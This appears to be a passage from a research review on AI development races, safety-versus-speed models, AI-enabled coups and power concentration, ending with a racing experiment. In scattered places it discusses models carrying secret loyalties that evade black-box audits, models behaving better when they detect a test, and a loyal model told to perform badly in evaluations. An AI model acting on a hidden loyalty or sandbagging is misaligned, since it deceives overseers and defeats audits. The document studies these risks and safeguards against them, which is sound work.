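With a lead of 0.25 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.5, which means a 50% chance of disaster. The runner-up could match the leader by cutting its own safety to 0.25, but winning with that safety is worth 0.25 to it, the same as letting the leader win. If the leader raised its safety to 0.6, the runner-up could win with a safety of just under 0.35. Winning would then be worth almost 0.35 and losing only 0.30, so the runner-up would challenge. The leader can be fully safe without being challenged only if its lead is at least as large as the enmity, which is 0.5 here.

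Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, reach the same formula as a limiting case of a more general model. They also derive the runner-up's safety, which is 1 − e times the leader's, or 0.25 in the example. The runner-up is this reckless because its safety level matters only if it wins, and its recklessness stops the leader from taking more precautions.

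It makes sense to compare a lead with an enmity because the model measures capability by what safety costs. Going from no precautions to complete safety costs one unit. If complete safety would delay a developer by 12 months, a lead of 0.25 is three months, and the criterion becomes

lead needed = enmity × delay that full safety would cause

With an enmity of 0.5, the leader needs a six-month lead. This is enough even though its precautions take twelve months, because a rival could overtake it only by giving up half of its own safety, and would then be no better off than if it had lost.

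The enmity in this formula is the runner-up's, because the formula predicts what the runner-up would do. A leader that seems less threatening to its rivals can therefore be fully safe with a smaller lead. The formula also doesn't require an especially careful leader. Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same preferences, so a longer lead makes any leader safer. Their result supports having a clear leader but gives no reason to prefer the most safety-minded company.

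Reducing enmity can do the same work as lengthening the lead. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add a promise by every firm to donate a share of any enormous profits to good causes. If the firms promise a share τ, and consider money going to those causes to be a fraction w as bad as a disaster, the enmity shrinks by the factor

(1 − τ) / (1 − τw)

If half the profits are promised and w is 0.2, enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.28. A leader with a lead of 0.25 would then raise its safety from 0.5 to 0.9 without any more compute. This works only if the firms believe the winner will pay, and Bova and colleagues concede that a winner might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

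### When developers do not know who is ahead

Companies keep many of their capabilities secret, so Armstrong and colleagues also solve the race with less information. They draw each team's capability at random, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely. A large μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. If n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses the smaller of 1 and μ/(en). If each team knows only its own capability c, it chooses the smaller of 1 and c/(en − e + 1). Their formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams:

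| Range of capability and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 3, e = 1 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

A race is safest when teams don't know anyone's capabilities, including their own, because a team that doesn't know whether it is ahead has less reason to take risks. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capabilities or everyone's depends on the race. If they know only their own, the weak teams take the risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. If they know everyone's, the danger comes from close races, which can happen between strong teams as well as weak ones.

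A safe lead is also harder to get when more teams compete. The average gap between the top two of n teams is μ/(n + 1), so it is half as large with five teams as with two.

In this race the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck through a parameter m, the decisiveness of the race, which measures how much a small advantage improves the chance of winning. At a decisiveness of 6, a score advantage of 0.1 gives a 65 percent chance of winning. In their example with an enmity of 0.9, the race is safer when each side knows where the other stands, unless decisiveness is above about 6, where that knowledge makes the race more dangerous.

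Decisiveness is hard to measure, so Emery-Xu and colleagues look for signs of it in how confident scientists are about what remains to be done. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942, the uncertainty had narrowed enough that the United States could forecast how much longer development would take, and it sharply increased funding.

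A mistaken belief about a lead can matter as much as a real lead. In 1957 the U.S. Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and might have hundreds by 1959. The United States built quickly in response, and by 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues use such cases to illustrate their model, which supports it less than testing it on cases they had not picked would.

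Their article also drops the assumption that only the winner is dangerous. If the loser's tests matter as much as the winner's and the enmity is 0.9, safety in the no-information race falls to as little as 55 percent of its previous level. Each side bears the full burden of its own precautions, but those precautions now control only half of the danger. A lead large enough for full safety under Armstrong and colleagues' assumptions may therefore be too small if the loser can also release a dangerous system.

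A longer lead can increase the danger. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models two states that learn over time and decide at each stage whether to deploy a risky technology or wait. If enmity is moderate, or the trailing state is too weak to have much chance of winning, it waits, and a clear lead keeps the danger down. But if enmity is high and the trailing state is fairly capable, it cuts corners because that is its only chance of winning. The danger then falls if it catches up, so a lead over a hostile and fairly capable rival could be more dangerous than no lead.

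### Giving compute to the careful developer

Armstrong and colleagues take each team's capability as fixed, but investors, governments and chip suppliers can change it by making compute cheaper for a developer they trust. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model what happens next. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety:

performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

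safety = A × (compute for safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

Safety here is the odds against a disaster, so a value of 9 means a 90 percent chance of avoiding one. The exponent α measures how fast safety grows with compute, and β measures how fast performance does. The exponent θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance.

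If a developer doubles its compute for both purposes, its safety is multiplied by 2^(α − θβ), so it becomes safer if θ is less than α/β and less safe if θ is greater. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so that safety and performance each grow with the square root of compute. Doubling the compute then improves the odds against disaster by 19 percent if θ is 0.5, but worsens them by 16 percent if θ is 1.5. Jensen and colleagues find that the same condition determines whether cheaper compute for everyone makes a race between identical developers safer or more dangerous, even though the developers can change how they divide their compute.

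If only one developer gets cheaper compute, a small discount makes a disaster more likely unless θ is low. With a large enough discount, the other developers can no longer compete, so the favoured one can turn its attention from performance to safety, and the risk of disaster falls towards zero. This last result depends on a fixed prize, as Jensen and colleagues acknowledge, and so does Polborn's result for a sole developer. A developer partway to dominance could therefore be more dangerous than either an ordinary competitor or an unchallenged leader, which is a problem for anyone planning to build up a careful company gradually.

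Whether to favour the more careful developer depends on how much more careful it is. Jensen and colleagues first treat carefulness as a belief about how expensive safety is. One developer judges the cost correctly, while its rival underestimates it. If the rival is badly wrong, cheap compute does more good when the careful developer gets it, because the rival would see little need to spend any of it on safety. If the rival is only a little too optimistic, cheap compute can do more good when the rival gets it, and subsidising the more careful developer often makes a disaster more likely.

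This happens because a less careful developer reacts more strongly to competition. When its careful rival gets cheap compute, it cuts safety to keep up, and the careful developer may be unable to make up for the loss. When the less careful developer gets the discount instead, it is under less pressure and can spend more on safety, while the careful one won't cut its precautions much in response.

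Jensen and colleagues describe this mechanism for a case where the careful developer differs from its rival in expecting to lose more from a disaster. In one example, it expects to lose twice as much, and subsidising the rival is safer at every value of θ they show. When they make safety ten times easier to produce and performance half as easy, subsidising the careful developer becomes safer at high values of θ, even though neither developer's attitude to disaster has changed.

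The finding that favours a much more careful developer also holds only if no developer except the winner can cause a disaster. If any developer can cause one, the careless rival remains dangerous after losing, and may be more dangerous because it cut corners trying to keep up.

Jensen and colleagues solved the model by computer for many combinations of values, so their claims are patterns that held across those values, not theorems. They had only a few language-model benchmarks to suggest how safety grows with compute. The developers in the model value safety only because a disaster would deprive them of the prize and impose losses. Jensen and colleagues note that a developer that cared only about safety would behave differently, but a company that needs investors and customers is probably not like that.

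### When two firms can slow down together

A careful developer might need no lead if its rival would slow down with it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can change speed at any moment, and give exact conditions for when the firms can slow down together and when they race. Let a be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and b the rate at which it shrinks with its rival's. Let g be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Let h measure the danger of racing, defined as the constant hazard that would make racing as unprofitable as the actual, changing hazard does.

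- If h is below (1 − g)(a − b), racing is an equilibrium, and the firms cannot keep to the pace of safety progress.
- If h is between (1 − g)(a − b) and (1 − g)a, both racing and keeping to the pace of safety are stable.
- If h is above (1 − g)a, racing at all times is no longer stable, but the slower pace is.

With a at 2, b at 1 and g at one half, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would prefer the slower pace, but neither can bring it about alone. If the leader slows down, its rival catches up. If the rival then slows down too, both can remain safe indefinitely. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has traded its lead for a short period of safety and earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start. The leader's decision therefore depends on what it expects the rival to do after catching up. Gan's estimate is more favorable to a lone careful firm,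 because one developer's restraint still achieves about a quarter of the benefit of a common rule.

Secrecy makes the slower pace harder to sustain. If each firm's new models stay hidden for a time L before release, a firm that breaks an understanding to go slowly can race unnoticed for that long. It builds a lead of (1 − g)L, where g is the pace of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed. If g is one half and models stay hidden for six months, the cheating firm gains three months of full-speed work. Its rival can race once it finds out, but it can't close the gap.

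When both outcomes are possible and the hazard has a low enough ceiling, the slower pace survives only if L is below a critical length. In a version with the same growth rates, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard, raising the hazard from 0.6 to 0.9 makes the critical length about seven times longer. Firms can tolerate more secrecy when racing is more dangerous, because cheating is then worth less. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, inside companies to report on models before release. This would shorten the time in which a firm could cheat.

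*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a companion model in which each firm can stop only once and for good. If a firm learns too slowly that its rival has stopped, racing until disaster can become self-enforcing. The same can happen when a firm learns of a stop with any delay and thinks its rival is probably the kind that never stops. If the firms are slightly more confident that their rivals will stop, they may either stop at once or race to disaster. Faster detection can then do harm before it helps, because a firm may prefer to wait for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. Stopping first becomes attractive again only when detection is faster still.

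Armstrong and colleagues find that openness can increase danger, while Fudenberg and Koh mostly find that it reduces danger. The results differ because of when developers can respond to each other. In Armstrong's model, teams choose their level of safety once, so they can use information only to judge how close the race is. In Fudenberg and Koh's, firms keep watching each other and can respond when a rival changes speed, so they can also use information to reward restraint and punish cheating. Real developers make many decisions over several years, which favours Fudenberg and Koh's model for most of the race, though the last decision before a decisive release may be closer to Armstrong's.

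### The Saviour's Trap

A developer's confidence in its own safety can be dangerous. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) studies the moment when either of two developers could release AGI. The first to release it takes the whole prize if it is safe, but both suffer the same catastrophe if it is not.

Suppose release costs 20, a catastrophe would cost each developer 500, and both have a 50 percent chance of building a safe system. A developer that releases AGI worth V expects 0.5V − 250 − 20. If it lets its rival go first, it expects −250. The expected loss of 250 from catastrophe is the same either way, so the developer releases its system whenever V is above 40. But the release has a positive expected payoff only if V is above 540. Tan calls the range between 40 and 540 the "suicide region". Developers in this region release their systems even though they expect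 a net loss, as they can in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

Now suppose one developer thinks its rival's chance of building a safe system is only 48 percent. Letting the rival go first then has an expected value of −260, and the developer will release AGI worth as little as 20. If it puts the rival's chance at 46 percent, it will release a system with no commercial value at all. Tan calls this extra motive the saviour premium:

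saviour premium = cost of catastrophe × (own chance of safety − rival's chance of safety)

The premium grows with the harm a catastrophe would do, so the developers most worried about AI have the most reason to hurry. Tan calls this the Saviour's Trap and points to Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, whose leaders have all justified competing partly by arguing that leaving AI development to others would be dangerous.

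The developer's reasoning is sound if its rival is about to release a less safe system. It fails when both developers believe they are the safer one, or when waiting would have made both systems safer. In Tan's model, the chance of a safe system rises with the time τ spent on safety research, as 1 − exp(−λτ), where λ is the speed of learning. If λ is 0.5 a year, the chance is 39 percent after one year and 63 percent after two. If a developer that is 4 percentage points safer than its rival makes everyone finish after one year instead of two, the lost year lowers the chance of a safe system by 24 points, far more than the developer's advantage adds.

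Tan concludes that a larger catastrophe would not deter the race, which seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh's finding that a higher hazard makes slowing down easier. In Tan's model, if a developer doesn't release now, its rival will release at the same level of risk, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the choice. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm can delay the danger by slowing down, so a greater danger gives it more reason to do so. Tan's result fits a rival that will certainly release within days, but fits less well when the rival is months from finishing or might also wait.

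Tan argues that a careful developer could escape the trap if reliable monitoring showed that its rival would be unable to release AGI for a long time. The leader could then ignore the race and wait until release was worthwhile in itself. Near the end of the race, however, the rival might learn from the same monitoring that it was about to lose everything, and it could release an unsafe system in desperation. Tan would therefore combine monitoring with an agreement to share the prize. In the example above, the loser would have to receive about 48 percent of the value to keep competition from causing a premature release.

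### What someone would have to measure

Applying the Δ/e rule to a real company requires knowing the size of its lead, the delay that full safety would cause and the enmity of its closest rival. The lead, in months, is the easiest to estimate, although public estimates mostly compare released models and the rule concerns what developers have internally. A company could record how much time its safety work adds to each project, but this would measure only the delay from its current precautions, which may be far less than the delay needed to make a much more capable model safe.

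Enmity is even harder to estimate. Executives could say what risk of disaster they would accept to avoid losing to a particular rival, but they have reasons to misstate it, and their answers might change when a rival was close to winning. Even moderate uncertainty about these quantities greatly affects the estimate of the lead needed. If full safety would take between 6 and 24 months and the rival's enmity is between 0.2 and 0.8, the lead needed ranges from about 1 month to 19 months.

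Deciding whether to give a careful company more compute would require other measurements. Researchers could train models with different amounts of compute for capability and for safety, then run the same tests on all of them to estimate α, β and θ. The results would be useful only if the tests tracked the risk of catastrophe, and a model may behave better when it detects a test. Outside evaluators would also have to compare the careful company's safety with its rivals', since the company's own opinion draws it into the Saviour's Trap. Tan notes that nobody can directly observe the chance of a safe system or the full harm from a catastrophe.

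The most important quantity may be how rivals react when the careful company gains compute, since they could give up, slow down or cut corners. Measuring this would require tracking competitors' safety spending, testing time and release dates before and after a large change in one company's compute. Most of that information is private, and a new chip deal often coincides with new models, investors and rules, any of which could explain the rivals' behavior.

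## Arguments about when a developer becomes powerful enough to seize control

The models in the last two sections count only accidents, such as an AI escaping its developer's control. In those models, a developer with a long lead and good safety work looks harmless, even if it could use that lead to rule everyone else. Dario Amodei has acknowledged this danger in his own industry, saying that after authoritarian governments, "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves" (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports that he also told an interviewer he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power a few companies were gaining.

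*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published by the research group Forethought, presents the most detailed version of this worry. It examines how one person or a small group could take over a state using AI that outdoes top human experts at strategy, weapons research and similar work. Nobody has yet seized power this way. The case rests on reasoning about future systems, the history of ordinary coups and invented scenarios, so it can show how a seizure might happen but not how likely one is.

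### Doing without other people

Davidson and colleagues share Anthropic's worry that AI could replace the "many hands" a usurper has always needed, and they estimate how large the replacement workforce could be. By 2030, the largest AI company might have 100 million H100-equivalents, meaning AI chips whose combined peak speed matches that of 100 million Nvidia H100 chips. If AI used computation as efficiently as the human brain, those chips could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies of a human-level worker. Each copy would work around the clock, almost five times the hours of an American employee, so the total would match 5 million to 50 billion people. The world has about 20 million full-time researchers, so the estimates range from a quarter of that workforce to 2,500 times its size. The range is wide because nobody knows how much computation a brain performs.

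The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025) that elites have shared wealth and power partly because they depended on workers and soldiers. He thinks that if this dependence ends, politics would change even without a coup, because elites would have less reason to keep supporting public education or democratic institutions. He considers this outcome unlikely but catastrophic, and asks who would control the people who control the AI.

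A developer that seizes control may have started with good intentions. Davidson and colleagues think the person most likely to seize power is someone who at first wants only a moderate amount of it, and who may come to believe that holding back would allow a catastrophe. In one of their scenarios, the head of a national AI project takes over the government because he fears that officials will misuse his technology. This resembles Tan's Saviour's Trap, although in Tan's case the developer releases a system too early instead of seizing power. Choosing a developer because it takes AI risk seriously may therefore offer little protection, since the same concern could become its reason to take control.

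AI systems could also become too loyal to a leader without anyone planning a coup. Company executives and heads of state have real authority, so it is reasonable for AI to follow most of their instructions. But an instruction may conflict with the law, or courts and officials may disagree about what the law is. If the designers haven't decided what the system should do in these cases, or decide hastily during a war, it may obey the leader.

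### Loyalties that nobody can see

A secret loyalty is a hidden aim that someone deliberately gives an AI system, so that it appears to serve its users while advancing the interests of one person or group. It differs from misalignment, where the hidden aim is accidental.

In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues judged that putting a secret loyalty into a leading model unnoticed would be very difficult because the work would involve too many people. That protection weakens as AI takes over AI development, because fewer employees would see each step and a model with a secret loyalty could help pass it on to its successors. A government or an army might later use those successors without its officials knowing about the loyalty.

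Whether auditors can find a secret loyalty in an AI model depends largely on what the developer lets them see. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built small test models and found that auditors who could only question the models mostly missed the loyalty, while checks of the training data detected it. Auditors also need to understand the developer's methods. If one developer is far ahead, outsiders may be unable to recognise a hidden loyalty even with full access, and the developer's own AI tools can't be relied on to check because they might share the loyalty. So well before a developer could overpower anyone, its lead can become too large for anyone to verify that it is trustworthy.

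### Why exclusive access matters

A small group could gain an advantage by being the only people with the best models, even if no army or ministry used its AI. Davidson and colleagues expect access to narrow, because there could be fewer leading developers and fewer people within each developer with access to the strongest models.

Davidson and colleagues find the reasons to expect fewer leading developers stronger than the reasons to expect more. The cost of training a frontier model was growing 2.5-fold a year when they wrote, which favours the richest companies, and governments might also merge projects for security. The reasons to expect more developers are that the compute needed to reach any fixed level of performance was falling threefold a year, and that the number of groups in their data on the most expensive models has risen from four in the two decades before 2020 to more than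 twenty since.

Who has access to the best models within a company gets less attention. Many employees now need these models to do their jobs. If AI automates those jobs and the company restricts dangerous abilities for safety, the chief executive and a few colleagues could be the only people left with full access. A company's share of the world's compute doesn't measure this risk. A developer with 20 percent of the compute, where one person controls the strongest systems, could be more dangerous than a developer with 30 percent, where thousands of employees use them.

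Carvalho suggests that even without a coup, a dominant AI supplier could cut off a country that relies on it, stopping work much as a national strike would.

### Safeguards

Davidson and colleagues believe that safeguards could reduce the risk to very low levels if work on them starts early. The first group of safeguards is rules about how people may use AI. Developers would train models to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone evade a developer's security or insert a secret loyalty into a model. Governments would bar officials from using state AI for partisan ends and would buy military AI from several independent suppliers. They would also divide command of military AI so that no one person could direct enough of it to stage a coup.

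To enforce the rules, the report recommends that several independent teams test whether models follow them, and that outside auditors see the training data, the code and the model's internals. Security would have to protect against senior executives as well as outsiders. For example, a developer could divide the work among teams so that no single team controls every stage, and have more than one person review all code. Developers could also record a digital fingerprint of each finished model and store copies in several places, which would expose later tampering. Finally, a company could ask a trusted team to try to break these protections under realistic conditions.

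The remaining safeguards share information and authority more widely. Developers would tell employees, legislators from all major parties, and independent experts what their internal models can do and who is using how much compute. Contracts between companies and governments could let each side veto dangerous projects, and the law would protect whistleblowers.

Davidson and colleagues want to prevent any one person from controlling dangerous AI abilities, but they don't want developers to release those abilities to everyone, because that would help terrorists and hostile states. They would share strategic advice widely but give cyber abilities first to people who defend important systems. Several government bodies would oversee weapons research, and auditors and employees would have access to the AI that builds AI.

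A powerful leader could remove many of these protections. Davidson and colleagues still expect the protections to help, because other powerful people would resist losing their own access or vetoes. They also think many would-be usurpers would act only if a clear chance appeared. Both reasons are plausible but weaker against a determined leader in an emergency, when secrecy and speed are easiest to justify. Overly strict safeguards could also fail, because a company that loses a lot of productivity to them has a good excuse to drop them.

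### How a small lead could grow

A developer or country might also gain overwhelming power gradually and legally, by growing faster than everyone else. Whether a small lead can have this effect depends on the kind of growth. Let x be an actor's strength, such as its economic output. Under ordinary exponential growth, strength grows in proportion to itself:

dx/dt = x

Two actors that start at 1.0 and 0.8 then grow by the same percentage, so the leader always remains 1.25 times as strong. Now suppose that growth speeds up as an actor gets stronger:

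dx/dt = x²

An actor that starts at x₀ then has strength

x(t) = x₀ / (1 − x₀t)

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) uses an equation of this form for countries after AGI. The reasoning is that a country could spend its output on more AI and robots, which would produce more output, which would pay for still more AI and robots. If one unit of time is a year, the two actors develop as follows:

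| Time in years | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Leader's share against two such followers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 38% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.33 | 1.5 | 43% |
| 0.75 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 10.0 | 2.86 | 3.5 | 64% |

The follower stays three months behind the leader. For example, the leader reaches a strength of 2.0 after six months and the follower reaches it after nine. But each month of lead gives a larger advantage as time passes, so a lead limit set in months might be safe at the beginning but far too generous a year later.

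Real growth could follow this equation only for a while, because it gives the leader infinite strength after one year. Forethought also notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much. But the pattern doesn't depend on this equation. In a different example in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a leader's advantage grows from about 20-fold to 150-fold in one unit of time, although both sides follow the same curve.

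The result can reverse if the followers cooperate. If the two followers in the table traded so freely that they grew as one economy, they would start at 1.6 and reach 8 after six months, when the leader would have 2. Forethought therefore concludes that a country could outgrow the others only if it had more than half of world output, at least when the others traded among themselves. The United States has about a quarter, but together with its allies it has more than half, so a coalition could meet this condition more easily than a single country.

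A single company would have a much harder time. Forethought imagines one that has a temporary monopoly on frontier AI and owns $1 trillion of machinery, buildings and other physical capital, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. Even if the rest of the world's capital didn't grow, the company would need almost nine doublings to match it. That would take about nine months if its capital doubled every month, but almost nine years if it doubled once a year, which was Forethought's original estimate for the period just after AGI. Rivals would probably have caught up in AI before nine years had passed. In a later correction to the essay, Forethought called faster doubling more plausible if AI has first improved itself a great deal.

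### When the first AGI project could become a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build AGI could gain a decisive advantage if its AGI quickly improved itself into superintelligence. The project's lead would then be large enough for it to impose its will on everyone else. Its leaders would have to decide whose instructions the AGI follows, and by default they would probably give themselves the final say. They might choose to share the resulting power, but everyone else would depend on that choice.

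Whether one project could seize control depends on how fast, large and concentrated the jump in capability is. Progress would have to be too fast for others to respond, and continue long enough to give the project abilities that mattered militarily or economically. The project would also have to make most of that progress alone. If it needed foreign chip factories, outside investment or a national power grid, the people who provided them could demand a share of control. Forethought says nobody knows how fast, large or concentrated the jump would be, and describes its note as unfinished work that the author doesn't plan to continue.

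Forethought argues that a private company is the least likely to end up governing the world, because its own government has far more force and can monitor it or take it over. A government project has no overseer at home, although other states could threaten war or withhold parts needed to make chips. An international coalition is harder to stop from outside, since it might include the whole chip supply chain and most of the countries that could object, but its members can restrain one another. As a coalition expands, the world therefore relies less on outside resistance and more on the members' ability to refuse their own leaders.

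### What the others must be able to resist

These arguments imply that no actor, however well-intentioned, should be able to defeat all the others combined. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points to the same limit, saying that a country or coalition stronger than the rest of the world combined could become a de facto world government.

Some philosophers would set the limit at this point even for a ruler who never abused the power. Philip Pettit describes freedom as not being under anyone's domination, so a slave with a kind owner is still unfree. On that view, people become less free as soon as a developer could overrule them all, whatever it decides to do.

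If strength were a single quantity, this limit would be 50 percent of the total. In practice the others may not all resist. Suppose only a fraction c of the remaining strength would oppose the leader. The leader's share s is then safe only if

s < c / (1 + c)

If everyone else resists, the limit is 50 percent of total strength. It falls to 33 percent if half of the remaining strength resists, and to 20 percent if only a quarter does. These figures are illustrations, since nobody can add up chips, soldiers, money and legal authority on one scale. But they show that a leader can become too powerful without growing if its opponents become less willing or able to act together.

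The limit could be lower still inside a country. Davidson and colleagues note that small military units have sometimes carried out successful coups because the rest of the army didn't intervene. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that anyone who predicts catastrophe from concentration has to explain, beyond the actor's size, how its influence would become harmful and why the means of correcting it would fail. By that standard, a developer with a large share could still be safe if courts could stop it and officials would enforce the courts' orders.

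A leading AGI project could create danger before it is powerful enough to seize control, because other countries may fear that it soon will be. Forethought warns that these countries might steal the project's models, cut corners on safety or attack it to avoid being dominated. To avoid provoking them, the project would need to stay well below the point where it could seize control, and convince others that it was doing so.

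### Knowing that the limit is near

In the table above, the leader's share against two followers rises by five percentage points in the first six months, seven in the next three months, and 14 in less than two months after that. An inspector who checked once a year would find the leader at 38 percent on the first visit and far above half on the next. When growth accelerates like this, an early warning would have to come from what drives the growth, such as the share of a developer's research that AI does.

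Much of the information about how powerful a developer has become stays inside the company. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) points out that developers use their most advanced systems internally first and might never release some of them, so power could build up without anyone outside noticing. The paper proposes that companies set rules about who may use internal models, create a board to supervise that use, and describe each model's abilities to selected government agencies before using it.

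Such reports could reveal warning signs, such as a fall in the number of people with full access to the strongest model or a widening gap between internal and public models. Another test would give outside auditors a model with a deliberately planted hidden loyalty. If the auditors could no longer find it, outsiders would no longer be able to check the developer. There is no agreed danger level for any of these signs, and a company that wanted to hide its progress could instruct a loyal model to perform badly in tests.

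### Why a lead might not last

In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson doubt that any country could gain lasting control by being first. They argue that competition in AI has no finish line, and that a country with better AI has a temporary advantage, which others then copy. In their view, the country could make its advantage permanent only by conquering its rival, threatening it with annihilation or destroying its ability to develop AI.

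They give examples of how AI knowledge spreads. Google published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, and kept its methods largely secret. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which worked in a similar way. Competitors had learned where to put their effort just by seeing that the approach worked. Anthropic has also reported that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models, which they could use to train their own.

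Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of a 40 percent chance that, once AI fully automates AI research, better software alone would produce three years' worth of ordinary progress in the first four months. A rival that copied all of the leading developer's advances after a four-month delay could then remain three years behind, measured at today's pace of progress. The rival would also have less to copy if the leader stopped releasing its best models. And if only a few people and their AI systems knew the methods, rivals would have fewer employees to hire or bribe.

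Arbel and Tokson reply that self-improvement would probably bring diminishing returns and be limited by the supply of chips, factories and electricity. Rivals could then catch up once their own systems began to improve themselves. The two sides disagree mainly about this, and examples from 2017 to 2025 can't resolve it because AI had not yet taken over AI research. Arbel and Tokson also acknowledge that some leads last for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories and practical skill, so a lead in AI that came from owning most of the chips might last longer than one that came from a clever idea.

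Being first may bring a developer little lasting commercial power. Arbel and Tokson note that customers can switch easily between models and often care more about cost or speed than about having the smartest one. Carvalho agrees that extreme economic concentration depends on how cheaply rivals can catch up. But Carvalho also describes a danger that would remain even if cheap copying gave everyone access to AI that replaced workers and soldiers, which is that each country's rulers could need their own people less.

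### States, and developers that act together

States have armies, courts and police, and can easily find a developer's data centres. Arbel and Tokson add that even very advanced AI might not disable a rival's nuclear weapons, many of which are not connected to networks. These obstacles make it harder for a company to overthrow a state or for one great power to subdue another. They give much less protection against a head of state who uses AI to take over from within, because that person already commands the army and may control the nuclear weapons. A government can stop a dangerous company by seizing it, but this may create a more dangerous combination of AI and state power.

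Having several developers helps if they can check one another's systems and offer alternatives when the leading one misbehaves. Davidson and colleagues still see a serious risk of a coup when several companies are equally capable, because an executive or senior official could exploit a position inside one of them. The companies could also collude. If there are four equal developers, any three acting together have 75 percent of the total.

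No division of power can completely prevent a group from seizing control, because some group of actors will always have more than half of the total. Forethought gives the example of 100 people who each control an equal part of the economy. If 51 of them could trade only with one another and outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Fear of being excluded next might stop the first group from forming, but a shared ideology or a strong government could remove that fear and hold the group together.

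A limit on each developer's share therefore works only if the developers are independent of one another. Davidson and colleagues warn that separate suppliers of military AI may share a weakness. An army that buys AI systems from four suppliers is still exposed to a single secret loyalty if all four used the same company's AI to build them.

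## A laboratory experiment on racing and falling behind

Models of AI races assume that developers work out their best response to one another, which real people often fail to do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid volunteers to compete in a simple technology race and recorded when they gave up safety for speed.

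### How the race worked

The volunteers signed up through Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies, and played in anonymous pairs. Each took the role of a company competing for "technological supremacy". The instructions did not mention AI.

In each round, both players simultaneously chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more in that round. If both players chose Safe, they earned 1 unit each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other earned 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after each round from the fifth onward. The player who had taken more steps won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

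A winner who had played Unsafe could lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the pair. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had played Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing everything. A player who lost the race faced no such risk.

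Fernández Domingos and Han's formulas give these expected earnings, in units, for players who never change their choice:

| Player's choice and rival's choice | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe against Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe against Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Unsafe against Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Safe against Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

When the maximum risk is 10 percent, Unsafe gives a higher payoff whatever the rival does. At 60 and 90 percent, a player limited to these two strategies does best by matching the rival. But a rival can finish half a step ahead of a player who is always Safe by playing Unsafe once and Safe from then on. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, playing Unsafe once carries only a 10 percent chance of a setback.

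### What the players did

Of 471 recruits, 340 finished the experiment, and the main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: players would choose Safe more often at 90 percent risk than at 60 percent, and their general attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would predict how often they chose Unsafe. Neither prediction held. Players chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time at both risk levels, and their choice of gamble did not predict how often they did so.

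Fernández Domingos and Han later added the 10 percent condition, in which players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. The difference is significant in a direct comparison, but not in regressions that adjust for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. The groups also differed in nationality, with South Africans making up 69 percent of the players in the 10 percent condition and 23 percent in the 60 percent condition.

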